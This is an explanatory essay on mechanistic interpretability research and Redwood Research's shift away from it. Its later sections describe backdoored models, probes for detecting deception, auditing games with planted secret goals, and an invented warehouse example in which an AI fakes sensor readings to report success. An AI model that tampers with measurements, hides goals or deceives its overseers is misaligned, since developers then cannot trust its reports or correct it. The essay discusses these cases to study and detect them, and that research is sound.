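Edge pruning was also fast enough to use on CodeLlama-13B, a model over 100 times larger than GPT-2 small, though it needed 32 high-end graphics processors. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and False". When the prompt explained the task in words, a circuit with 1,041 of the model's 3,872,820 connections got 79.25% of the answers right, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt gave worked examples instead, a circuit with 1,464 connections got 87.25%, compared with 89.25%. The circuits shared 653 connections, which suggests that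 the model evaluates the expressions in a similar way in both cases. The researchers examined a small region of the circuit and left the rest for later work, so nobody knows what most of those connections do.

### A common benchmark

By 2025 there were many methods, and most papers tested their own method in their own way. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), set common tasks, prompts and metrics. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, doing arithmetic, and answering simple multiple-choice and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, plus a small network trained to contain a known circuit.

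The benchmark scores a method instead of a single circuit. If m is the logit difference, its measure of faithfulness is

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing)),

where "nothing" means the model with every component patched. Each method has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. One of the two main scores is the average distance between f and 1 across these sizes, so 0 is best. Random circuits score about 0.7.

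EAP-IG did best overall. The benchmark's published comparison omits ACDC but includes exact patching of every connection, the procedure that EAP approximates. On indirect objects in GPT-2 small, exact patching scored 0.02 and EAP 0.03. On the same task in Qwen 2.5, a half-billion-parameter model, exact patching scored 0.49, EAP 0.15 and EAP-IG 0.02. Mueller and colleagues had to give exact patching fewer examples because it is so slow, which may partly explain its worse score on Qwen. They also point out that the effect of removing one connection imperfectly predicts the effect of removing many together. For larger models, exact patching took too long to run.

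The low scores look inconsistent with the EAP result of 3.47 in the edge pruning comparison. This is partly because one study used logit difference and the other KL divergence, and partly because the benchmark averages over the full range of circuit sizes. Circuits with fewer than 5% of the connections make up only a twentieth of that range, so a method whose circuits recovered nothing up to 2% of the connections and everything from 5% upwards would still score about 0.03. But people mostly want to read circuits smaller than that. The 68 connections for greater-than, for instance, are 0.2% of the model. A method can therefore score well and still fail at the sizes that matter most for a human explanation.

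*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that two strategies worked particularly well in a competition based on the benchmark. One combined the results of several methods, and the other discarded components whose effect varied too much between examples.

### Different prompts, different circuits

Attribution methods are now routine. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, applies EAP-IG to GPT-2 small and three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, and selects the smallest circuit that reaches 85% faithfulness. Researchers are still trying to make the estimates more accurate. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a correction for curvature, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) proposes a different analysis of the gradients.

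A more accurate estimate doesn't help if the circuit changes with the prompts. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), sampling new prompts or rewording the same ones can produce a different circuit. The variation from sampling is partly a technical problem, and the paper offers a method that reduces it. The variation from rewording may have no solution, because nobody can try every wording. If so, a search finds the circuit for a particular set of sentences, and a general circuit for "identifying indirect objects" may not exist.

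*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports faithfulness scores on this task for circuits found with EAP that keep 5% of GPT-2's connections. A circuit found on ordinary two-person sentences scored 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. A circuit found on sentences with added filler scored 0.33 on the ordinary sentences, higher than the circuit found on the ordinary sentences themselves. All these scores are far below 1, which normally means a match with the full model, so they confirm that EAP does poorly at small circuit sizes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) adds that the result depends on how researchers define the graph, select connections and measure faithfulness.

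Choosing the best of several candidate circuits is also difficult. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran each discovery method 30 times per task with different random seeds. Faithfulness, the usual measure, sometimes favoured the worse of two circuits, even when both had the same size and came from the same method.

One response is to require proof, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a search that checks a circuit against every value the rest of the network could take for inputs within a small range. None of the other methods does this; they test circuits against zeros, averages or a sample of altered prompts. However, the experiments are on vision models, and the guarantee covers only the chosen range of inputs.

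### The work that remains for people

Each of these searches returns a circuit as a list of connections. In the indirect object study, further experiments were needed to explain the circuit. They showed, for example, that the S-inhibition heads pass information about a position to the name movers, which then attend less to that position. ACDC could have found the same heads without revealing this.

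Language models can now attempt some of this interpretation. In the system described in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, an AI agent proposes a role for each component and designs experiments to test it, and another model then groups components with similar roles. A researcher still supplies the task and the circuit. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a test of this skill with 84 circuits, in which an agent must label every component and work out what the whole circuit does. The circuits average fewer than two components and have at most ten, so success on them would be little evidence that an agent could explain a circuit with 26 heads, let alone one with a thousand connections.

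People also choose the units to search over, and most of these searches assume that heads and MLPs are sensible ones. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) doubt this in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, because a single head often does several unrelated things. If they are right, even a perfect search over heads would return parts with no single description.

Researchers must choose the task, including the altered prompts, before the search begins. If the altered prompts replace one name with a random name, the search targets whatever makes the model prefer the right name to a random one, which differs from preferring Mary to John. Conmy and colleagues also recommend choosing a clearly defined behaviour, because a vague one would produce a mixture of circuits that is harder to interpret. Their algorithm therefore reduced the work of studying the kind of behaviour that REMIX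 had already favoured, but it didn't show how much of a language model's behaviour is of that kind.

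## Whether the behaviours chosen were typical of language models

Researchers picked most of the behaviours in these studies, such as identifying indirect objects, because they looked easy to explain. Even with faster search tools, more studies of the same kind would cover only the share of a language model's behaviour that is like this, which could be most of it or only a small part.

### Streetlight interpretability

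In Redwood Research's announcement of REMIX, Shlegeris called this kind of work "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He suspected that tasks like identifying indirect objects or completing acronyms, where the model runs a simple algorithm, were the exception, and that models usually do well by using "huge piles of correlations and heuristics". He cited preliminary work at Redwood on how a model chooses between "is" and "was", a choice that seemed to depend on a huge number of small effects.

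If Shlegeris was right, the problem wasn't only the amount of work involved. He said it wasn't at all obvious how to use any existing technique on a computation that simple heuristics describe poorly, or even how to state the goal of interpretability in such a case.

He went ahead anyway, describing the residency's research as work on a part of the problem that he strongly suspected was solvable, while other projects at Redwood looked for ways to explain a wider range of behaviour. He thought those other projects were plausibly the best direction, but he still found each new streetlight example useful, even if ten more might be enough. The announcement also argued that explaining behaviours had taught Redwood how to build better tools and led to causal scrubbing, and that many of the practical lessons would carry over to more advanced systems.

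These are good reasons to do some work of this kind, but they mostly concern learning how to do interpretability. They do little to show that the explained behaviours resemble the unexplained ones. Nobody had a reason to expect that studying behaviours chosen because they were easy to explain would reveal the difference between a deceptive model and an honest one.

### How small models choose between "is" and "was"

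Ryan Greenblatt, by contrast, studied how models choose between "is" and "was" because the behaviour was a large one. Both words are common, and according to Shlegeris and Greenblatt, the choice between them accounts for a relatively large part of a small model's loss. Greenblatt looked at several models with two to four layers and tried to find everything that went into the choice.

Many cues can help predict the next word. In an invented example, a text has reached "The old bridge over the river". An earlier past-tense verb or a date like 1890 makes "was" more likely. The word "currently" favours "is", unless it occurs inside a quotation from 1890. Anything that helps to predict the word is worth learning, so a well-trained model should use many such cues. Greenblatt recalls a real case in which the model attended more to a word if it was capitalised, while another effect subtracted from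 the result.

He rewrote the model as a sum of terms of different orders. First-order terms cover what each word contributes to the prediction by itself. Second-order terms correct for pairs of influences that act together, third-order terms for triples, and so on. He then tried to work out what each term did and which he could simplify or set to zero. This involved a lot of plots and, in Shlegeris's words, "a truly abysmal number of examples" of web text.

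### Splitting a prediction into interactions

MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, all at Redwood, later set out the mathematics of such sums in *Generalized Wick Decompositions* (2023), where they thank Greenblatt and Joe Benton for unpublished work on the subject. The paper doesn't describe the "is"/"was" study, but it shows what it means to separate an interaction from the things that interact.

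The simplest case is the average of a product of two quantities that vary from text to text:

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov[X,Y]

E stands for the average, and the covariance, Cov, is whatever the two separate averages can't predict. For three quantities there are five terms:

E[XYZ] = E[X]E[Y]E[Z] + E[X]Cov[Y,Z] + E[Y]Cov[X,Z] + E[Z]Cov[X,Y] + κ(X,Y,Z)

The last term, the third cumulant, is what remains after accounting for each quantity alone and for every pair. The sum has one term for each way of dividing the quantities into groups, so four quantities give 15 terms and five give 52. MacLeod and colleagues regard such a sum as a form of explanation, because its terms account for the value of the average. They hope most of the terms will be close to zero, which would leave a short explanation.

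The Wick decomposition does the same for the value on a single text. Suppose an attention head gives an earlier word a weight x, and that the information it collects there would push the model towards "was" by y at full weight. The word's contribution is xy, which splits up as

xy = E[XY] + E[Y](x − E[X]) + E[X](y − E[Y]) + ε,

where ε is the part due to the particular combination of x and y. In an invented example, the average weight is 0.2, the average push is 1 and the average of their product is 0.3. On the text in question, the weight is 0.5 and the push is 3, so the contribution is 1.5.

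| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Average contribution | 0.3 |
| Unusually high weight | 0.3 |
| Unusually strong push | 0.4 |
| Both together (ε) | 0.5 |
| Total | 1.5 |

A third of the contribution comes from the interaction between where the head attends and what it collects, so a researcher who understood each only separately would miss that third.

MacLeod and colleagues extend both decompositions from products to any function of the inputs. With two inputs, the interaction is the average result when both come from the same text, minus the average when they come from different texts. This connects the method with causal scrubbing, where the score depended on which inputs researchers drew together, because the interaction term measures how much that choice matters.

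These sums are always exact, so writing one down doesn't show that anyone understands the model. They help only if a few terms account for most of the total. A Wick decomposition with n factors has 2^n terms, or 1,024 for ten factors, and each extra layer multiplies more factors together. Greenblatt says that by the fifth order the calculations were enormous and hard to run efficiently. He got further with custom-built "polynomial" language models, presumably because a polynomial is already a sum of products.

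### What the "is"/"was" study found

Greenblatt says he got "moderately far". He could list many of the heuristics the models used, but he found no easy way to write down the whole computation. The only obvious way to reproduce the models' statistics was to train another model.

Most of this work was never published. There are no public figures for how much of the behaviour Greenblatt's heuristics explained, and other researchers can't check whether a better method would have found something simpler. Greenblatt isn't sure he was working at the right level of abstraction, and says he did many things that were "kind of dumb".

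Some of the complexity may also come from English. Any model would need many cues to predict "is" or "was" well, so even an ideal explanation would probably be long. The parts of a long explanation can still be understandable, as some of Greenblatt's heuristics evidently were. Other parts were less clear, and he describes one step as using an MLP to "just compute some random stuff". The study therefore supports Shlegeris's guess about the number of small effects more than it supports the idea that each effect is unintelligible.

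It is also only one behaviour. Its size makes it more representative of what a model ordinarily does than a task chosen for being easy, but a behaviour that depends on nearly everything in the text could be messier than average.

### One mechanism or most of the effect

Greenblatt thinks researchers choose easy behaviours to study and also break models up in ways that draw attention to the parts they can understand. An experiment may then show that a mechanism affects the answer, and the researchers conclude that this is how the model finds the answer. They have shown only that the mechanism is part of the process, and other parts might matter more.

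Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's choice between "is" and "was" depends on 270 mechanisms whose effects simply add up. The largest, a head that responds to dates, accounts for 12% of the model's performance on the choice. The next nine account for 4% each, and the other 260 for 0.2% each.

| Mechanisms explained, largest first | Share of performance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12% |
| 10 | 48% |
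| 110 | 68% |
| 220 | 90% |
| 270 | 100% |

A paper on the date head could be entirely correct and still leave 88% of the performance unexplained. Changing the date would reliably change the prediction, and patching the head would confirm that the effect passes through it. After the tenth mechanism, each further paper would explain only another 0.2%. If the same total came from five mechanisms, the first paper would look almost identical. Researchers could distinguish the two cases only by measuring the share of performance explained.

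Even well-known components can score badly on that measurement. In a written dialogue between Greenblatt, Neel Nanda, Shlegeris and Habryka in December 2023 (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023), *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*), one participant roughly estimated that replacing a model's induction heads with a short program doing strict induction would recover perhaps 10–20% of what the heads contribute. This is lower than the 35% that Redwood had measured for the standard account in its two-layer model.

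A better result in the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* concerns head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers in the indirect object circuit. Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Cody Rushing studied the head on ordinary text and concluded that it performs "copy suppression", which means it lowers the probability of a word that the model was about to repeat from earlier in the text. Lowering the logit of a name is one instance of this behaviour. According to the dialogue, the head kept 77% of its usefulness when the researchers restricted it to copy suppression.

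This test is fairer than most because the researchers studied what one component does everywhere, so they couldn't choose only the sentences that suited them. But the figure fell to 30–40% when they used a more specific account of what determines where the head attends. One participant in the dialogue objected that this was far from a complete explanation.

Another participant suggested that the test itself might cause some of the missing performance. Removing or swapping a value puts the model in a state that it never meets in normal use, and other parts may then fail for reasons unrelated to the explanation. The reply was that there is no particular reason to blame the test rather than the explanation. Both can contribute, and a single percentage doesn't show how much each does. Retraining the model to adjust to the replacement would help, and the same participant was in theory willing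 to accept this, but the retrained model might also learn to make up for a bad explanation.

### Proteins, gases and transformers

Shlegeris and Greenblatt also consider a stronger claim, which Greenblatt credits to Shlegeris. Perhaps every description of a transformer at a higher level than its mathematical operations loses a lot. If so, circuits with named parts would remain rough approximations no matter how much effort researchers put in.

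They compare this with biology, where a researcher can discuss proteins or cells without mentioning every atom. Shlegeris explains that proteins make good units because things in a cell jostle about, and two pieces of the same protein interact far more than two pieces that aren't attached to each other. Few interactions therefore cross a protein's boundary. In a transformer, all the components share one residual stream. Shlegeris thinks clumps of activations that interact mainly among themselves would be extremely unnatural there, and probably don't exist.

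Greenblatt also thinks evolution produces much sparser things than gradient descent, though they aren't easy to understand either. Gradient descent is the training procedure that adjusts all of a model's parameters together in small steps.

The comparison gives a good reason not to expect protein-like parts, but it can't rule them out, since training might produce structure that the architecture doesn't require. A participant in the 2023 dialogue offered some evidence that it does, pointing out that some attention heads seem strongly involved in induction while others seem to have nothing to do with it. This would be surprising if every model's functions were spread evenly across its parts.

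A higher-level description doesn't have to consist of clumps either. Temperature and volume are good variables for describing a gas, as Lucius Bushnaq mentions in a comment on Greenblatt and colleagues' dialogue, even though the gas's molecules don't form separate groups. But temperature works because the details of individual molecules average out. In a language model, the details often determine the answer. For example, a single capital letter can affect the choice between "is" and "was".

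The strength of the claim also depends on how much loss counts as a lot. Greenblatt concedes that proteins are a poor level of analysis for many purposes. The indirect object circuit was a lossy description too, but it still let researchers predict which sentences would make GPT-2 small fail. John Wentworth, another commenter, argued that in many sciences a small set of variables almost completely determines an outcome, and that interpretability researchers should look for such sets. Rohin Shah replied that they already do, but that they don't recover 99% of the loss, even on a piece of behaviour, while keeping the explanation sparse.

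Greenblatt still hasn't given up on understanding models at some level. He thinks people can learn how crows make decisions without knowing how crow neurons work, and that the same could be true of an AI system pursuing a goal. Such research would be different from tracing circuits upwards from individual attention heads.

### Larger models and better units

The models in the "is"/"was" study were even smaller than GPT-2 small. A larger model might have room for one general representation of when events take place, while a two-layer model has to rely on lists of words. Greenblatt accepts that his results may not fully transfer to larger models. His impression is that size helps in some ways but mostly doesn't improve the situation. He gives no measurements to support this, so the reliance on small models remains a gap in his evidence.

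Others, including Sharkey and colleagues, doubt that attention heads are the right units. According to a common theory called superposition, models store more features than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions and using only a few at a time. A head or neuron would then look messy because it takes part in many features.

Researchers try to separate these features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rebuild an activation x from a large stock of directions:

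x ≈ Σ aᵢdᵢ

Each direction dᵢ stands for one feature, and the number aᵢ, which is never negative, says how active it is. Training minimises

|x − Σ aᵢdᵢ|² + λ Σ aᵢ.

The first part penalises errors in rebuilding x, the second penalises using many features at once, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. GPT-2 small's residual stream is a vector of 768 numbers, so an autoencoder with 16 times as many features as dimensions would have 12,288 features. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is active and try to say what the texts have in common.

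If superposition is why the old results are messy, better autoencoders could make them look much cleaner. One side of the 2023 dialogue called this argument coherent but noted that it changes the case for the field. The low scores would no longer be encouraging in themselves, and someone would have to argue separately that the new units will improve them.

Bushnaq doubts that these features are the units a model computes with. He imagines a network that draws animals on request. Its first 30 layers turn the request into 50 numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and the next 30 layers draw an animal from those numbers. An autoencoder trained on the second half might find a "giraffe" feature and an "elephant" feature, and a larger one might find "fat giraffe". But by this stage the network no longer uses the idea of a giraffe. Someone could set the 50 numbers to draw a unicorn, even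 if the network had never seen one. To understand how the network draws, a researcher would need the 50 numbers rather than a list of the animals people ask for.

The pseudonymous commenter nostalgebraist replied that language models differ because they do a huge number of things but only about one at a time. A text rarely involves the height of an animal, the mood of a Latin verb and a piece of Rust code. A model would waste space by keeping separate variables for all of them, so it reuses the same dimensions for different tasks. An autoencoder with a limited number of features would benefit from describing animals by 50 shared properties, because a separate feature for each of a thousand animals would leave less room for everything else.

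Sam Marks and two collaborators trained autoencoders on Pythia-70m, a small language model, and on a copy with random weights. Features that come only from the text should appear in both. With random weights, most features had no obvious pattern and were active on more than 10% of tokens, and the most interesting ones responded to a single token, such as "man". The trained model's features looked much better, so autoencoders pick up something the model has learned. But the experiment doesn't show that a model uses these features in its own calculations. Bushnaq's drawing network has also learned a great deal, and its misleading giraffe feature would probably disappear too if someone randomised its weights.

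Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, address that question more directly. Researchers replace the model's MLPs with a sparse network and trace how its features affect one another and the answer on a single prompt. Goodfire's replication used this method on the greater-than task and found many narrow features, which is roughly what one would expect if Shlegeris's guess about piles of heuristics were right.

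Another approach is to train a transformer with most of its weights held at zero, so that each part can interact with only a few others. This would create the sparse interactions that Shlegeris finds missing. But this is a new model built to be readable, and an explanation of it may not hold for an ordinary model that does the same task.

### The global workspace result

The best recent evidence that a model's computation can be described in readable terms comes from much larger models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) studied several of Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers computed a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to output that token, now or later, on average over a thousand prompts. Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully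 active at any moment, and their words often name something the model is computing.

When the model is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", its direction for "spider" becomes active, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step like this, such swaps changed the answer to fit the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

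Gurnee and colleagues call this set of representations a workspace, after a theory of human consciousness in which information becomes accessible once many brain processes can use it. They take no position on whether models have experiences. The workspace matters to the argument about levels because its units have names and changing them changes the answer predictably. Shlegeris's comparison with proteins gives no reason to expect such units.

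But the workspace accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations, and the model does much of its routine work without it. The researchers removed the ten most active directions at each position across a band of layers. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still mostly predict ordinary text and do simple tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model was processing a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo as a famous author in the passage's language but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

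One experiment bears closely on Greenblatt's question. When the model had to predict the next word in a passage about past events, it correctly used the past tense, but "past" never appeared among the active workspace words. When the model was asked when the events took place, "past" did appear. The model had the information both times but put it into the workspace only when it had to state it. Choosing between "is" and "was" in running text is probably the routine kind of prediction, so even a perfect reading of the workspace might not solve Greenblatt's problem.

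The researchers didn't try to explain the rest of the model, so their experiments don't show that it consists of piles of heuristics. They also haven't found what causes a concept to enter the workspace, so they can't yet trace the spider example back to particular weights, as a REMIX team would have wanted to. The method covers only concepts with a single-token name, and some of its readings make no sense.

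The researchers also picked tasks in which the difference between routine prediction and flexible reasoning was clear, and they say they can't predict which of the two an arbitrary task will involve. They don't know whether smaller models have an equally rich workspace, or any at all. If the division holds up, choosing between "is" and "was" was a fair sample of routine prediction but a poor guide to how a large model reasons in several steps, which a two-layer model may hardly do.

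## Why and when Redwood moved away from interpretability

Redwood moved away from interpretability years before Gurnee and colleagues published their study of large models. Its leaders began to doubt mechanistic interpretability around when the residents arrived, and a year later Redwood was working on something else.

### When the doubts began

When Redwood Research advertised REMIX on 27 October 2022, it called mechanistic interpretability "one of the most promising research directions for helping prevent AI takeover". The same announcement included Shlegeris's worries about streetlight interpretability, but he took them as a reason to expect less from the research and didn't suggest stopping it.

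Shlegeris and Greenblatt's podcast gives the fullest account of what happened next. They recorded it about five months before Redwood Research (2026) published it on 4 January, and they were recalling events from more than two and a half years earlier. An AI edited the transcript for clarity and Redwood spot-checked the result, so the general story is more reliable than the exact wording.

Shlegeris remembers asking himself, during a week's break in the residency in about December 2022, whether mechanistic interpretability deserved so much of Redwood's effort. He became more and more sceptical as he thought about what it means to understand a model and why Redwood seemed to be doing so badly at it. Greenblatt, who was probably away that week, puts the change earlier. He says they were "already much more pessimistic" before REMIX began.

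In 2023, when his memory was fresher, Shlegeris wrote that Redwood began to realise in about November 2022, through its causal scrubbing experiments, that its explanations were substantially incomplete. Even this date can't be exact, because the October announcement already mentions causal scrubbing analyses of induction heads and of the parentheses classifier, and describes their results as useful.

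| Date | Event | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|
| 27 October 2022 | Redwood advertises REMIX with optimism about interpretability | The announcement |
| About November 2022 | Redwood starts to see its explanations as seriously incomplete | Shlegeris, writing in 2023 |
| Before the residency | Redwood's leaders are already much more pessimistic | Greenblatt, speaking in 2025 |
| About December 2022 | Shlegeris reconsiders the whole direction during the break | Shlegeris, speaking in 2025 |
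| March 2023 | Outside critics report that Redwood is moving away from circuits | Their critique, which Redwood saw in draft |
| First half of 2023 | Redwood looks for problems where model internals give an advantage | Shlegeris, speaking in 2025 |
| August 2023 | Redwood releases a benchmark for detecting measurement tampering | The benchmark's release |

These dates fit together if the change was gradual. Redwood could have been hopeful in October, disappointed by its scores in November and ready to question the whole direction by December. Applications closed on 13 November, so Redwood may have begun to doubt the research after some residents had applied but before they arrived. It could still have had good reasons to go ahead, since it had promised people places and wanted to train them anyway. But neither man explains how the pessimism Greenblatt remembers affected the decision to run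 the programme.

### The argument for leaving

Shlegeris and Greenblatt don't set out a formal argument in the podcast, but their reasons amount to four claims.

- Redwood's explanations accounted for much less of the models' performance than it had expected.
- When Greenblatt studied an ordinary behaviour, the choice between "is" and "was", he found a mess of small effects.
- For each safety problem that Redwood considered, there seemed to be an easier approach that didn't require an explanation people could understand.
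- Redwood's leaders were better at working out what a developer should do with little time and few resources than at long, ambitious scientific projects.

The low scores and messy behaviour show at most that interpretability is hard. A hard project can still be worth doing if nothing else will solve the problem, so the case for leaving depends heavily on whether easier approaches exist. The claim about Redwood's strengths could justify Redwood leaving even if everyone else should have stayed.

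### How complete an explanation has to be

The causal scrubbing scores disappointed Redwood partly because its researchers had expected so much. Greenblatt says the literature at the time had led them to think these mechanisms were better understood than they were. Some papers had specific flaws and others just sounded too confident, though he acknowledges that Redwood may have read them carelessly.

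A low score is a problem only if safety requires a high one. The sceptical side of the December 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* argued that safety does require a high score, because most of a language model's performance comes from abilities that a much weaker model also has. They roughly estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 that recovered less than 98% of its performance on web text would do no better than GPT-3.5.

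Suppose, with invented numbers, that guessing from word frequencies alone gives a loss of 7.0, a strong model has a loss of 2.0, and a weaker model has a loss of 2.1. The weaker model has (7.0 − 2.1) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 98% of the strong model's performance. An explanation that recovers 90% of the strong model's performance corresponds to a loss of 2.5, which is worse than the weaker model's. It might cover grammar and common facts but leave out everything that makes the strong model more dangerous than the weaker one.

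The reply was that the strong model may get a few crucial things right that the weaker model gets wrong, and probably isn't slightly better everywhere. An explanation could cover some of those crucial things while missing a lot of routine detail. The sceptics accepted that this was possible, but pointed out that nobody could tell from the percentage whether it had happened. One participant wasn't convinced that anything like 99% was necessary, but said they would be notably less optimistic about the field if it were, because they expected models to contain many boring heuristics that interact in complicated ways.

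The estimate shows that a score of 90% on ordinary text gives little assurance that an explanation covers a model's most advanced abilities. But the estimate applies to explanations of a whole model, and a researcher could instead measure performance only on tasks that the weaker model can't do. The sceptics themselves suggested doing this by looking for a circuit that preserved 80% of a large model's advantage over a small one on, say, hard multiple-choice questions, though they expected the attempt to fail.

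By 2023, Shlegeris had become less sure of what the scores implied. He had originally thought the explanations were definitely too incomplete, but now he thought that nobody could be confident they were complete enough. He still credited the negative results with leading Redwood to abandon interpretability a few months later, and he was glad they had.

### Looking inside a model without explaining it

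During its reassessment in late 2022, Redwood asked which problems nobody could solve without access to a model's internals. Shlegeris says that even for these, the sensible first project often didn't involve the kind of explanation Redwood had been producing.

This is a narrower claim than saying that internals are useless. A black-box method uses only a model's inputs and outputs, while circuit research tries to explain the computation between them. Many methods lie somewhere in between, because they use a model's activations without explaining how the model produced them. The most common is the probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. If x is the vector of activations at some layer, a typical probe computes

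p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b))),

where p is the estimated probability that the text has some property, such as containing a lie. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that x has only two entries and that training gives w = (2, −1) and b = −1. For x = (1.5, 0.5), the sum w·x + b is 1.5, so the probe gives a probability of about 82%. A probe on GPT-2 small's residual stream would have 768 weights, and a computer could train it in seconds.

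In the 2023 dialogue, one participant imagined asking a model an innocent question somewhat related to escaping its developer's control, and seeing all its neurons for murder and deception activate. This wouldn't catch most deception, but it would be an informative warning. Another replied that it would be more effective to train a probe for murder and deception at a middle layer and watch it at suspicious moments. This doesn't require finding the right neurons, or even assuming that single neurons represent such things. Asking the model questions might be simpler still.

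A participant more favourable to interpretability agreed that the probe was the obvious thing to try first. They would have trusted a sparse autoencoder feature somewhat more, if researchers could find one, but expected deception to split into many subtle features that overlap with ordinary reasoning about other people. The sceptics conceded that studying the connections between such features, and testing them by intervention, could improve on a probe, but this would take far more work than watching a neuron activate.

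Probes also have a serious weakness, because they need labelled examples of whatever they are supposed to detect. Nobody has a collection of real cases in which an advanced AI system secretly plotted against its developer. People can write stories about deception or instruct a model to lie, but a probe trained on these may learn to recognise fiction or obedience instead. A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, so in principle it could reveal something nobody had thought to look for. The case for probes, the easier approach, is therefore strongest when researchers know what they want to detect and can produce good examples of it.

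In the dialogue, Redwood's leaders also distinguished mechanistic interpretability from less ambitious methods that work with a model's internals. One participant had given up writing a critique of the field because *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* had already made similar points. But they thought that essay went too far in extending its pessimism about mechanistic interpretability to the less ambitious methods. They considered several of those promising, including some that involve no understanding of the internals at all.

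### Redwood's search for a fair test in 2023

In the first half of 2023, Redwood looked for problems on which methods that use a model's internals should beat black-box methods. According to Shlegeris, Redwood planned to work out which features of future AI systems would make it hard to judge them by their behaviour, and then build small experiments with the same features. Around this time Redwood also adopted a rule of trying the simplest method first and comparing everything else with it.

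One project concerned backdoors. A model has a backdoor if it behaves normally until a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase, appears in its input, and then does something harmful. Black-box testing is unlikely to find a backdoor if the tester doesn't know the trigger. Redwood tried to detect the harmful behaviour while the model was running by looking for unusual activity inside it.

Causal scrubbing suggests one way to detect a backdoor, which is to look for inputs on which supposedly interchangeable values stop being interchangeable. Redwood began with complicated methods that drew on such ideas, but simple baselines did better, and Greenblatt says Redwood took too long to find this out. He also found the earlier literature on backdoors surprisingly unreliable, which made the work harder.

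This result is awkward for interpretability because Redwood had good reason to want the complicated methods to do better. It had invented causal scrubbing and chosen a problem that seemed to suit it. But Shlegeris and Greenblatt give no figures for the comparison and don't say which baselines did better. A simple baseline might itself use the model's activations, for instance by measuring how far they are from their usual values. If so, the result counts only against sophisticated uses of the model's internals.

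Redwood also worked on consistency losses, which penalise a model during training when its answers to related questions are inconsistent. It wrote a lot about the idea but found no experiment it was excited about. Greenblatt still thinks the area is promising.

### Measurement tampering

The most developed of these projects was the benchmark for detecting measurement tampering, released in August 2023. An AI tampers with a measurement when it makes the instruments report success without achieving the outcome they are supposed to measure. Suppose a company asks an AI to keep a warehouse secure and checks the result with a camera, a door sensor and a weight sensor under the goods.

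| What the AI did (invented example) | Camera | Door sensor | Weight sensor | Goods still there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped a thief | Normal | Normal | Normal | Yes |
| Failed to stop a thief | Empty shelf | Forced | Too light | No |
| Let the thief in and faked all three readings | Normal | Normal | Normal | No |

The company can recognise the failure in the second row without any special method. It has difficulty distinguishing the first row from the third because the measurements are identical. Training the AI to produce good readings rewards both equally, and faking good readings may be easier than catching thieves.

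More sensors would help only if the AI couldn't fake those too. But an AI that plans the deception presumably represents the difference between goods that are safe and those that only look safe. A method that could extract this from the model's activations would have an advantage over one that uses only the sensor readings. The problem therefore seems like a good test of whether internals help, and it doesn't require tracing a circuit.

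Greenblatt expected the project to be fairly easy, but the team took a long time to find test settings they liked, partly because the available models were so weak. He also expected developing new methods to be interesting, but very simple methods worked best, and better than he had expected. He still considers the project's motivation sound and blames himself for not accepting simpler settings sooner.

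The models' weakness could explain some of this outcome, since a small model that barely represents the situation contains little hidden information for a sophisticated method to extract. Redwood's experiment suggests that elaborate methods weren't needed in 2023, but it is weaker evidence that they never will be.

The benchmark had little influence. Shlegeris remembers few citations, though one was in OpenAI's study of whether a strong model can learn well from a weaker one's imperfect supervision (weak-to-strong generalisation). That study used simpler settings and methods and received far more attention. Greenblatt attributes much of the difference in attention to promotion. Shlegeris's main regret about Redwood's work in this period is its choice of such strange and abstract settings. He now thinks Redwood should have accepted problems where access to a model's internals was merely likely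 to help, without first trying to prove that black-box methods must fail.

### Auditing games and system cards

By 2025 researchers had more capable models to study and better ways to compare methods. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, such as a secret goal, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. The organisers know the flaw, so they can check whether each team found it, and they can compare methods by giving teams different tools.

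Greenblatt sees the auditing games run by Sam Marks and others at Anthropic as support for Redwood's earlier view. He says investigators in these games have looked at which individual features were active and haven't needed a detailed explanation of how the model works. He thinks even weak, quickly developed tools would plausibly have worked in every case so far.

His description is also partly favourable to interpretability, since features come from research on sparse autoencoders and looking at them can evidently help an investigator find a hidden flaw. But he cites no trial in which the weak tools he has in mind found the same flaws, so his claim can be no stronger than "plausibly". The organisers also plant the flaws, which may make them easier to find than flaws that arise by accident during ordinary training.

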